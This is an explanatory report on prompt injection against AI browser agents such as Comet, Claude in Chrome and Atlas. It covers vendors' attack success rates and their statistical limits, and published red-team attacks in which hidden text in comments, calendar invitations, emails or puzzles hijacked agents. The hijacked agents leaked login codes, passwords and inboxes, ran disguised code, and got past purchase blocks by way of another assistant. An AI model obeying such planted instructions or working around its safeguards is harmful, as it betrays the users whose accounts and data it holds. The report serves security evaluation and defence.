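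Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors in this way, one for text and one for screenshots. The text detector beat all sixteen general models they tested on F1, a score that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read them as HTML and 7.4% when it read them as Markdown, a simplified text format. GPT-5.5 flagged about 21% in both formats. If these rates hold for emails, the text detector would raise about three false alarms over Maya's 39 harmless emails in Markdown, or about one for every two such inboxes in HTML. GPT-5.5 would raise about eight per inbox in either format. The text detector is also at least a hundred times cheaper to run than the leading models.

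These results may show only that the new detector is very good at finding the kind of attack that Perplexity could already find. The original detector and the text patterns determined which pages were considered, so any injection that both missed is absent from the data. In addition, about 96% of the injections are worded as explicit commands, which earlier work found easier to detect than disguised ones.

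A separate detector seems worth having even when the model is good. Chen and colleagues gave models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had detected the attack when asked only to classify the page. A deployer could use this without access to the model's internals by having the model check the page in a separate step.

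Perplexity can also run an attack loop like OpenAI's. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, part of the same project, a set of models rewrites an injection after each failure, using a critic's account of what the target agent did. The attackers were existing models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with no special training. In a simulated environment, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven target models. With up to 64 attempts per task, the rewritten injections succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% to 95% against the other six. The experiment tested models without the full safeguards of a finished product, but it shows that a deployer can find weaknesses in a model it doesn't own.

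A firm that builds its browser agent on Claude but doesn't own the model can't train Claude to resist the attacks the firm has found. It can improve its own detector, limit what the agent may do, or switch to another model. Switching may not help much, since attacks succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks.

### Could the provider share its methods instead?

A critic of integration could reply that the provider and the deployer can remain separate firms and only need to cooperate. The provider could train its model against attacks that deployers send in, publish its methods, and test its customers' products.

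Firms already share some of their defenses. Everyone who rents GPT-5.6 gets a model that OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues published the training procedure in enough detail for another large developer to attempt something similar. Perplexity has released the original BrowseSafe detector and its data, so any model provider can train on them.

OpenAI won't release GPT-Red, to keep such a capable attacker away from criminals. But it can run GPT-Red against other firms' products, and it has done so once, with an AI agent built by Andon Labs that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. In the live system, GPT-Red then got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.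 The attack worked because false details made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested. This is roughly what a deployer would want from its provider, though one vending machine is very different from a service for thousands of customers, each with its own harness. A provider with its own browser agent would also have a reason to test that agent first.

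After finding an attack like the one on the vending machine, a firm still has to fix it. OpenAI can train its models to be more suspicious of messages that claim to come from an administrator. It would be more reliable for the harness to check who sent a message before the model reads it, but only Andon Labs can make that change to the vending machine. In its own browser agent, OpenAI could make both changes and release them together.

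## What have the firms claimed, and how far do their numbers reach?

An agent can be quick to repair and still not be safe enough for Maya's mailbox. Most of what outsiders know about its safety comes from the firms' own announcements, which mix hopes, warnings and test results. Only the test results are evidence that an agent is safe, and nearly all the published results for browser agents are Anthropic's.

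### The announcements of 2025

When Anthropic launched its Chrome pilot in August 2025, it published results from tests of 123 attacks drawn from 29 scenarios. Claude did what the attacker wanted 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic ran these tests in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude asks for approval less often, so an attentive user in the ordinary mode may have been safer than the figures suggest. It also tried four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in an invisible form field or a tab's title. The protections cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic did not say how many attempts it made.

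Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The figure comes from only 123 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 18%. The range should be even wider, because several tests shared a scenario.

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's long-term goal was for users to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". In the same statement he called prompt injection an unsolved security problem and predicted that attackers would spend significant time and resources on it. He listed OpenAI's defences but gave no figure for how well they worked.

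Willison replied that he lets a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system can't be held accountable. He also thought Stuckey's prediction about attackers undermined the case for relying on guardrails. In application security, he argued, "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will find any way past the guardrails, however obscure.

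An agent also differs from a colleague in how widely a single scam can work. A scam that fools one colleague won't fool them all, but every copy of an agent runs on the same few models, so an email that fools it in one mailbox may well fool it in thousands.

In November, Anthropic reported a stronger test, in which an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining techniques that Anthropic knew to be effective. Against Opus 4.5, a new model at the time, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the original launch and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts and counted only attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

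The launch safeguards halved the attack success rate in August but made little difference against the November attacker, at least for Opus 4.5. A safeguard's benefit depends on the attacks, so a firm can't measure it once and rely on that figure afterwards.

The 1.4% is a rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed more than once on average, although the measured successes may all have come from a few environments.

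### What have OpenAI, Google and Perplexity measured?

In its December post about Atlas, OpenAI described the web as an "effectively unbounded surface area" and repeated its goal of an agent that users can trust like a colleague. It hoped to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. But it didn't say how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much the retrained agent improved.

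In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of several large developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included one prompt injection score, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google's documents for the Gemini 3 models included none. Anthropic had tested its model against prompt injection in four settings, including the browser.

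Anthropic has also published figures for OpenAI's models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and other developers. People competed to hijack AI agents in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. With one attempt, the chances were 0.2% and 3.1%.

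A competitor published this comparison, and it covers coding, tools and the control of a computer screen, so it provides little evidence about Atlas or its successors, but it does provide some about OpenAI's training. GPT-5.5 scored 20.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its automated attacker, GPT-Red. That training seems to have helped little against these attacks, which other people wrote, unless GPT-5.5 had already received similar training.

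Perplexity's research on BrowseSafe measures how well its detectors recognise attacks, and how often attacks succeed against other firms' models in a simulation. It does not measure how often attacks succeed against Comet in everyday use. A user choosing between Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's agent therefore has no common test to compare them by.

### The test that Anthropic retired

By August 2026, Anthropic's original browser test was no longer useful because none of its attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even when Anthropic switched off the probes that scan incoming content and the classifiers that check actions. Anthropic replaced it with a harder test, with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses).

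On the harder test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded without extra safeguards, compared with 3.8% of those that reached Opus 5. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, attacks still succeeded 16.7% of the time. With the current probes and action classifier, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

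In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with its best safeguards. Nine months later, attacks on essentially the same model and safeguards succeeded twelve times as often. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic had found better attacks. Some of the rise may also have come from letting the model reason before acting, which Anthropic did only in the later test. Anthropic also changed how it graded the results, but the new method produces fewer false positives, so it should have lowered the rate.

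Anthropic reported its test accurately, but the 1.4% applied only to the attacks it was using at the time. Anyone who read the figure in 2025 as the chance that an attack would work was badly misled.

News coverage of the newer result shows how easily people can again mistake a test with no successful attacks for a solved problem. When Anthropic reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 with full safeguards, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this "a big deal" because OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. The old test had also ended with no successful attacks, but Anthropic then looked for stronger attacks and found them.

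### Why does Opus 4.8 have three different success rates?

Anthropic has published success rates of 31.5%, 0.5% and less than 0.08% for attacks on Opus 4.8. All three seem to come from the same 129 simulated web environments, with ten attempts in each (1,290 in total). The tests differed mostly in the system around the model.

| Published | Protection | Reasoning before acting | Successful attempts | Environments with at least one success |
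|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | None | Yes | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| May 2026 | None | No | 17.8% | 60 of 129 |
| May 2026 | Deployed safeguards | Yes | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| May 2026 | Deployed safeguards | No | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| July 2026 | Probes and action classifier | Yes or no | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The May figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, and the 31.5% is for the model alone. People who use Claude in Chrome or Cowork should not get the model alone, because Anthropic always runs its probes in those products. A company that rents Opus 4.8 and adds no protection of its own might get something closer to it. That company couldn't copy the probes, because they are trained on the model's internal representations, according to the same card.

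The 0.5% figure is for the model with the safeguards Anthropic had deployed by May, probably the probes without the action classifier. In July, Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 in what it calls auto mode, with both the probes and the classifier, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded (0.078%).

That single success probably explains the figure on the help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, where Anthropic states that the current configuration reduces attack success to "less than 0.08%". Anthropic also warns there that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may not resemble the ones it tested. But one success is too little evidence for such a precise figure. Even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.37% by the usual statistical standard.

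The attack success rate in the table also depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per environment. Without safeguards, fewer than a third of individual attempts succeeded, but almost two thirds of the environments let at least one attack through. A criminal who can send Maya ten emails would care more about the second figure. The table counts an attack as successful only if a program in the test environment confirmed that the attacker's goal was met, such as a file being forwarded. If the email told the agent to leave a message from Maya's bank out of the summary and the agent did so, a program looking for a forwarded payslip would probably count the run as safe.

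For newer models, it can be hard to tell which model a test describes. Anthropic's September 2026 test of Fable 5.1 included a fallback that users also encounter. According to Anthropic, a classifier can block a request to Fable 5.1 and pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer. Including the fallback makes the test closer to the product, but any result published under the name Fable 5.1 may partly describe Opus 4.8, an older model that was much easier to hijack on its own.

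### What can a test with no successful attacks prove?

Suppose each attack on an agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could be after a test with no successes, statisticians usually look for the value at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a firm tries 3,000 attacks and none succeed, it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

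Anthropic's result for Opus 5 with full safeguards is based on 1,290 attempts. By the same formula, the true rate could be as high as 0.23%. Even that limit is too low, because the ten attempts in each environment are not independent tests.

Opus 5's results without safeguards show that the attempts were far from independent. Anthropic reports that 3.7% of attempts succeeded, or about 48, all in 11 environments. If the attempts had been independent, roughly 40 environments would have had at least one success. A weakness tends to let several attempts through in the same environment and none elsewhere. If each environment counts as one test, the sample shrinks to 129 and the upper limit rises from 0.23% to 2.3%. The right limit lies somewhere between the two, depending on how alike the ten attempts in each environment were.

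Small rates also add up when agents meet many attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attacks is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At Fable 5's rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attacks would have a 95% chance of hijacking at least one user's agent. At 0.1%, the chance would still be 63%. If Maya receives one hostile email a year, her own risk at the 0.3% rate is small, but a firm with a million such users would have about 3,000 hijacked agents a year.

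But treating the attacks as independent is wrong here too, and this time the assumption can understate the risk. An average success rate of 0.3% could mean that every hostile email has the same small chance of working, or that three in 1,000 always work and the rest never do. Anthropic's clustered results suggest something closer to the second case. An attacker who finds one of those three emails can send it to everybody until the firm notices.

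In Anthropic's coding tests in May, a trained automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and 200 attempts were enough to succeed at least once in 57.5% of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 7.03% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario. Instead, all 200 attempts failed in more than two fifths of the scenarios, so in the others the attacker must have succeeded more often than the average suggests. With safeguards on, the success rate per attempt fell to 2.09%, but 200 attempts were still enough in 37.5% of scenarios.

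When the model controlled a computer screen instead of writing code, the safeguards also lowered the attacker's success rate per attempt, from 7.14% to 5.11%, but they did not significantly change the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts. A safeguard can therefore reduce the number a firm reports without doing much to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

### Why the claim has no limits

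All these calculations depend on the tests being a fair sample of the attacks that an agent will meet. Such a sample is harder to draw than a pollster's sample of voters, because the firm doesn't know even roughly what the full range of attacks is, and attackers can change their methods to get past its defenses.

The claim the firm would like to support has to hold on any page, for any action Maya could take herself, and against attackers who study the firm's defences and change their methods in response.

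Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ texts of only 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many for a firm to try, and a hostile email can be much longer than that.

They also describe the attacker's aim mathematically, and this makes it clear what is missing from an attack success rate. Let p(x) be the probability that the text x makes the agent do what the attacker wants. A firm chooses n texts, tests them and reports the average:

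attack success rate = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)] / n

The attacker wants the text most likely to work among all the texts he could write. That text can succeed almost every time even when the average success rate is very low. If a firm tests 1,000 texts, and one works every time while the rest always fail, the published rate will be 0.1%. If the firm never thought of that one text, it will publish a rate of zero.

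In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human ingenuity, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

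The original developers had tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attackers. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in both system cards and warns that a fixed test can create a false sense of security. Its own browser test only partly avoids this problem. The red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused those attacks on other models. In the May card, Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The July card gives identical results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so Anthropic probably used the same attacks on Opus 5.

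If so, the 0% for Opus 5 means that its safeguards stopped 129 sets of attacks developed against an older model. That is an achievement, since those attacks worked 3.7% of the time without safeguards. The result doesn't show how Opus 5 would do against red-teamers who could see its safeguards block an email, then rewrite it and try again.

### Could a map of the attacks help?

A firm could make its tests more convincing without trying every possible text if it knew that they covered every kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis offer a map called PIAtlas for this purpose. They argue that successful injections rely on a fairly small number of techniques. An attacker can reword an attack endlessly and still be using the same technique.

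They sort the techniques into six classes by which of the model's decisions the attack interferes with. One class disguises where the text comes from, for example by formatting part of an email to look like the maker's standing instructions. Another gives the model a reason to comply, and a third makes the text hard for a detector to read. Attacks usually combine several techniques. In Maya's case, the delivery notice might claim to come from the agent's maker and also say that the payslip is needed urgently for a security check.

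To compare the map with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and classified thousands of them. They found that widely used tests for agents cover only part of the map. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to hijack a simulated email assistant, the attackers favoured the kinds of technique those tests include least often. One would expect this of attackers who adapt to defences, because firms have presumably done most to stop the attacks they test for.

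The competition data also shows that an average success rate is a poor measure of whether attackers can beat a defence. In LLMail-Inject and one other competition, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their aim. A firm that used all the submissions as a test would report an attack success rate of about 2%, which sounds fairly good, even though some entrants had beaten the defence.

If Anthropic or OpenAI reported a success rate for each of the six classes, readers could see which kinds of attack the firm had tried. A zero in all six would be much stronger evidence than a zero overall, but it still would not cover every page. Damianakis and Psounis describe the classes as an approximation, and say a new attack could refute their hypothesis that the six are complete. They count prompt injection among the problems that developers can contain but not solve.

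### Is it enough that attacks are getting harder?

The firms don't promise to stop every attack, and it may be unfair to expect them to. People keep using Chrome despite its security holes, and banks despite their losses to fraud. OpenAI says it aims to keep increasing the effort an attack requires. If hijacking an agent takes a skilled person several weeks and the usual reward is someone's payslip, most criminals will choose easier crimes.

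Anthropic's results give this argument some support. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, at first found no successful attacks on coding tasks against the latest Claude models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan had to train a stronger version to get useful results. Without safeguards, the stronger version succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5, released two months later. With the probes on, it succeeded in 4 against Opus 5.

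Anthropic also argues that its tests are harsher than real conditions in one respect, because its attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test and get many attempts at each. It says real attackers usually can't do this, because they don't know how their target has set up its agent and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is convincing for an agent that a bank has built for its own staff, but less so for Claude in Chrome, which anyone with a paid plan can install. An attacker can send hostile emails to his own mailbox, ask his own copy of the agent to summarise them, and write to Maya only when he has one that works. Maya wouldn't see the practice attempts, though Anthropic might notice them on its servers.

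Attacks on ordinary web pages also seem to be rare so far. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. If Maya's agent opened 1,000 random pages a month, it would meet an injection about once in eight years, and most of those would probably fail. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a low level. The low rate on web pages doesn't apply to email, because anyone who knows Maya's address can send her agent an attack.

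For most people on most days, the risk from a well-defended agent is probably small. It is much harder to tell from the falling attack success rates how much work an attack takes, because none of the firms' published results for browser agents gives the hours of skilled work needed to hijack the finished product. The first attacker does most of that work. Others can copy a working email without repeating it, so attacks stay difficult only if the firm finds and blocks each working one quickly.

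Attacks can also suddenly become easier. When a browser maker fixes a bug, rewording a web page will not normally bring it back, but resistance to prompt injection is less durable. The failure rate for Opus 4.5 with its safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7% once Anthropic had better attacks, and a criminal who found those attacks first would have had no reason to publish them.

New models do not always resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. Without safeguards, 5.9% of attempts in the browser test succeeded against Mythos Preview in May, and 29.7% succeeded against its successor, Mythos 5, in July. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding and computer-control tests. Anthropic disclosed the decline and said that the newer model struck a better balance on coding tasks because it was less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack. With safeguards, the success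 rate against Mythos 5 also fell to 0%, so a customer who saw only that figure would not know how much the product depended on the safeguards.

The reply that no security claim is absolute also leaves open how low a rate has to be. A rate of 0.3% might be acceptable for an agent that fills grocery carts but far too high for one that reads payslips. When Anthropic launched the pilot, it said it wanted to get its percentages "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely, but it didn't name a number. Anthropic also wrote the test, chose the attacks, graded the results and decided when they were good enough.

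Paying people to attack a model is a better way to estimate how much effort an attack takes. In 2026, Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts competed for prizes by attacking Opus 4.8 and other models directly, in 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. The contestants could adapt to each model's responses but did not know which model they faced. Anthropic entered Claude without the probes and other protections used in its finished products, so the contest measured the model alone. In July, Anthropic was setting up a similar contest for Opus 5. If it leaves the safeguards on this time, the result will be a better guide to how hard it is to get Maya's payslip than another score of zero on the 129 environments would be.

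## What happened when researchers attacked through ordinary web content?

Outside researchers have attacked finished browser agents with their safeguards on. Between August 2025 and August 2026, three companies (Brave, Zenity and LayerX) published reports of hijacking agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and several smaller firms. The attacks came through ordinary content such as a Reddit comment, a calendar invitation or an email. The researchers told the firms before publishing, so their reports also include how most of the firms responded.

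All three companies stand to gain from alarming results. Brave makes a browser and was building its own agent. Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced a $125 million funding round the same week it presented its largest set of attacks. LayerX advertises its browser security platform alongside posts such as *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (Noa, 2026). The companies chose which attacks to publish, and none gives a success rate, so their demonstrations can prove that an attack is possible but not how likely it is to happen to Maya. In several cases the firm reproduced the attack or acknowledged the risk.

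### Brave's attacks on Comet

The first attack, which Chaikin and Kaul Sahib demonstrated in *Agentic Browser Security*, began with a Reddit post. A user opened the post in Comet and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. Comet's assistant followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address on her Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her open Gmail account, and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The commenter could then take over her Perplexity account.

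Brave reported this to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the problem and made a first fix within two days, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack seemed to have stopped working, and Brave published its account a week later. It then added a note that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with attacks of this kind.

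Chaikin and Kaul Sahib also proposed defences, including checking every action the model proposes against what the user asked for. Anthropic added a similar check, an action classifier, to Claude in Chrome a year later. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his own website, that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

In October, Brave published a second attack on Comet, which lets users ask questions about screenshots of web pages. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice them, but Comet extracted the text and treated it as a command. The attack on Fellou, a browser from a smaller company, worked even with instructions in plain view, and the user only had to ask the agent to open the page. Brave later added an attack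 on a third browser, Opera Neon, and called the problem systemic. Its post records no reply from Perplexity or Fellou.

Trail of Bits, another security company, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers, with results ranging from false information to data leaking from one site to another. Trail of Bits sells security testing, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject, but Perplexity had trusted it enough to hire it to test Comet.

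### The calendar invitation that opened local files

Zenity's first published attack on Comet used an invitation to a job interview, which the user asked Comet to accept. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, instructions far below the invitation's visible details directed the agent to a website that the researchers controlled, and then to the files on the user's computer. The agent opened a file of passwords and sent out its contents by loading a web address that included them. Comet warned the user in one run, after the data had gone, and gave no warning in another.

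The researchers used two Google accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many different requests. Zenity Labs notes that an attacker can repeat this testing without limit and then needs only one attempt against the real target. But so much testing is conspicuous, which gives the firm running the agent a chance to spot the attacker early.

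Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, classed it as critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, the researchers found another way of writing a file's address that got past the fix. Perplexity issued a second patch, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February, 114 days after its report, that the attack no longer worked. (Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported in August that Zenity had bypassed the fix twice, but Zenity's own timeline from March records one bypass.)

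The fix, the best-documented repair in any of these reports, is a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the prompt contains. Users can still open the files themselves. The rule supports a bounded claim, but its first version missed a case, and the bypass shows that a bounded claim can also be wrong. Still, there is a limited number of ways to address a file, and a programmer can check them. Perplexity probably hadn't trained the model that Comet was using, but it could make this repair because it owned the browser.

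### Two firms and one password vault

Zenity also used a calendar invitation to get into 1Password, a service that stores passwords in an encrypted vault. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025, and Comet users could install 1Password's browser extension. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the vault automatically.

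The user again asked Comet to deal with a meeting. Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post reports that the agent opened the user's 1Password vault, revealed a saved password and sent it to the researchers. In a longer version of the attack, it changed the password for the whole 1Password account and sent them everything they needed to log in from another computer. The user saw only a message that Comet had handled the meeting. A second login factor would have prevented the account takeover, but not the theft of passwords while the vault was open.

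Zenity reported its findings to both firms on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. In a March 2026 press release, Zenity said 1Password had traced the root cause to the way Perplexity's browser carries out actions. 1Password had a good case, since its encryption and login checks had worked as designed and the agent was acting with the user's access.

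Even so, in January 1Password offered settings that turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before filling in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let customers ban the agent from chosen sites. Zenity Labs judges that a ban on 1Password's site would have prevented the whole attack. But someone has to set up the ban, and 1Password left its new settings off by default, so the strongest protections still depended on users who may never have heard of the attack.

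### Five browsers at Black Hat

In August 2026, Zenity presented a much larger set of attacks, which it calls PleaseFix, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The attacks worked on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge.

The attack on Claude in Chrome closely resembles Maya's case. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which was a friendly invitation to coffee that contained hidden instructions. Claude has a tool that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside the user's logged-in session. It refused to run code that looked harmful, so the researchers disguised theirs as a routine software component. Claude went on to write the summary while the code copied the contents of the Gmail inbox, including any payslip like Maya's, to the researchers' server.

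In other versions, the researchers gave themselves access to every file in the user's Google Drive and took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai by capturing login messages that arrived in the mailbox. Zenity Labs reports that the basic attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, because the JavaScript tool did not need the usual approval. The researchers call their attacks "zero-click", meaning that the victim never has to click on anything malicious. In the Drive version, however, the user did have to approve a plan for reading emails and helping with Drive. The plan looked reasonable, and most people would probably have approved it.

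Zenity first reported the problem on 27 December 2025, about a month after Anthropic had published its 1.4% attack success rate. The report went through HackerOne, which handles such reports for many companies. It was closed on 27 January as "informative", HackerOne's label for reports that contain useful information but don't call for an immediate fix. HackerOne closed a second report, which included the account takeovers, as a duplicate after a day, and Anthropic then ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. In August, Zenity wrote that the risks persisted.

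Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the researchers had tested. They planted a comment under a popular post on X and waited for a user to ask Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent the agent to a fake sign-up page that presented the harmful steps as part of signing up. Atlas then opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact.

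The researchers first had to get past a classifier that judged the page, a filter for injections, a check on sensitive sites and an instruction to ask the user before sending messages. Each depended on a model's judgement. The filter, for instance, worked well in English but barely reacted to Hebrew.

The researchers then tried to make Atlas buy something. It filled a cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to theirs, but its code blocked it from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers could not get around this limit in a couple of days of trying, so they had Atlas send a request to place the order to Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and completed the purchase.

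OpenAI's block worked as intended, and the agent could not press the purchase button. But the user needs the agent not to spend her money without permission, and OpenAI can't guarantee that by controlling a button. Amazon decides what Rufus may do and can add new ways to buy at any time. Rufus also could not tell a hijacked agent from the account holder.

OpenAI received both reports on 11 January 2026. On 17 February it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the attacks on Atlas and Claude remained unpatched. However, a Russian news report, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026), said OpenAI had confirmed that it had since strengthened Atlas's defences and extended them to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be right, since better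 classifiers make an attack harder without closing the route it uses.

Less is public about Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck reports that both had a block meant to keep the agent away from programs running on the user's own computer, and that the researchers quickly bypassed it. In the demonstrations, Gemini deleted servers in an Amazon cloud account and Edge corrupted a database. Google and Microsoft own their browsers, as Perplexity does, so owning the browser doesn't ensure that a block will cover every case.

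### A game with the wrong answers

LayerX's attack, BioShocking, takes its name from a video game whose hero accepts a false reality. In the test LayerX describes, a user asks an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, which teaches the agent that ordinary rules don't apply. The agent then has to copy text from another page, which is the user's private code repository at work. The text contains login credentials, and the agent hands them over to win the game.

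LayerX tried the same puzzle on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and three smaller products (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). All six leaked the credentials, which LayerX had put in a harmless test file. Mascellino notes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026) that none of the agents flagged the theft as breaking its rules.

Fewer people will ask an agent to play an unfamiliar game than to summarise their email, so BioShocking is probably less of a danger to Maya than Zenity's attack. But it is useful for comparing firms, because several received a report of the same attack. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic's fix failed. The three smaller firms never answered. Mascellino asked the firms for comment, but the article contains no replies. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple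 approach* (Horne, 2026) also relies on LayerX for the firms' responses.

Perplexity received LayerX's report only two days before the one about local files, which it treated as critical. It may have treated the two differently because an agent has little need to open local files, so Perplexity could ban that in code. But Comet's users want it to read and copy text on sites where they are logged in. LayerX suggests that the agent ask the user before reading from such a site. This would probably have protected the credentials, since nobody expects a puzzle to need access to a work account. However, Maya would say yes when the agent asked to read her email, because she had just told it to do so.

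### How did the firms respond?

The table sets the main reports side by side. For BioShocking, the responses are LayerX's account of them.

| Attack | Product | Reported | Firm's response | Last known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Reddit comment | Comet | 25 July 2025 | First fix within two days | Not fully fixed when Brave retested after publication |
| Faint text in a screenshot | Comet | 1 October 2025 | None recorded | Unknown |
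| BioShocking | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report | No fix reported |
| Calendar invitation, local files | Comet | 22 October 2025 | Classed as critical; banned file access in code | Researchers bypassed the first fix and confirmed the second |
| BioShocking | Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed | Fixed |
| BioShocking | Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | 30 October 2025 | None | No fix reported |
| Calendar invitation, password vault | Comet with 1Password | 3 November 2025 | Both firms added protections; 1Password found no vulnerability in its product | Strongest protections off by default |
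| Email, inbox and account theft | Claude in Chrome | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | "Informative"; then duplicate and ineligible | Still a risk in August 2026, according to the researchers |
| Comment on X, WhatsApp and Amazon | Atlas | 11 January 2026 | Acknowledged; later strengthened defences | No retest reported; Atlas closed in August 2026 |
| BioShocking | Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix | Fix failed |
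| Attacks on local programs | Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge | Before August 2026 | Not published by name | Unknown |

In three of these cases, researchers tested a firm's first fix and found that it failed or was incomplete. A firm's announcement of a fix is therefore weak evidence until somebody else has tried to break it. The ban on local files is the only fix for which the researchers published both the failed retest and the successful one.

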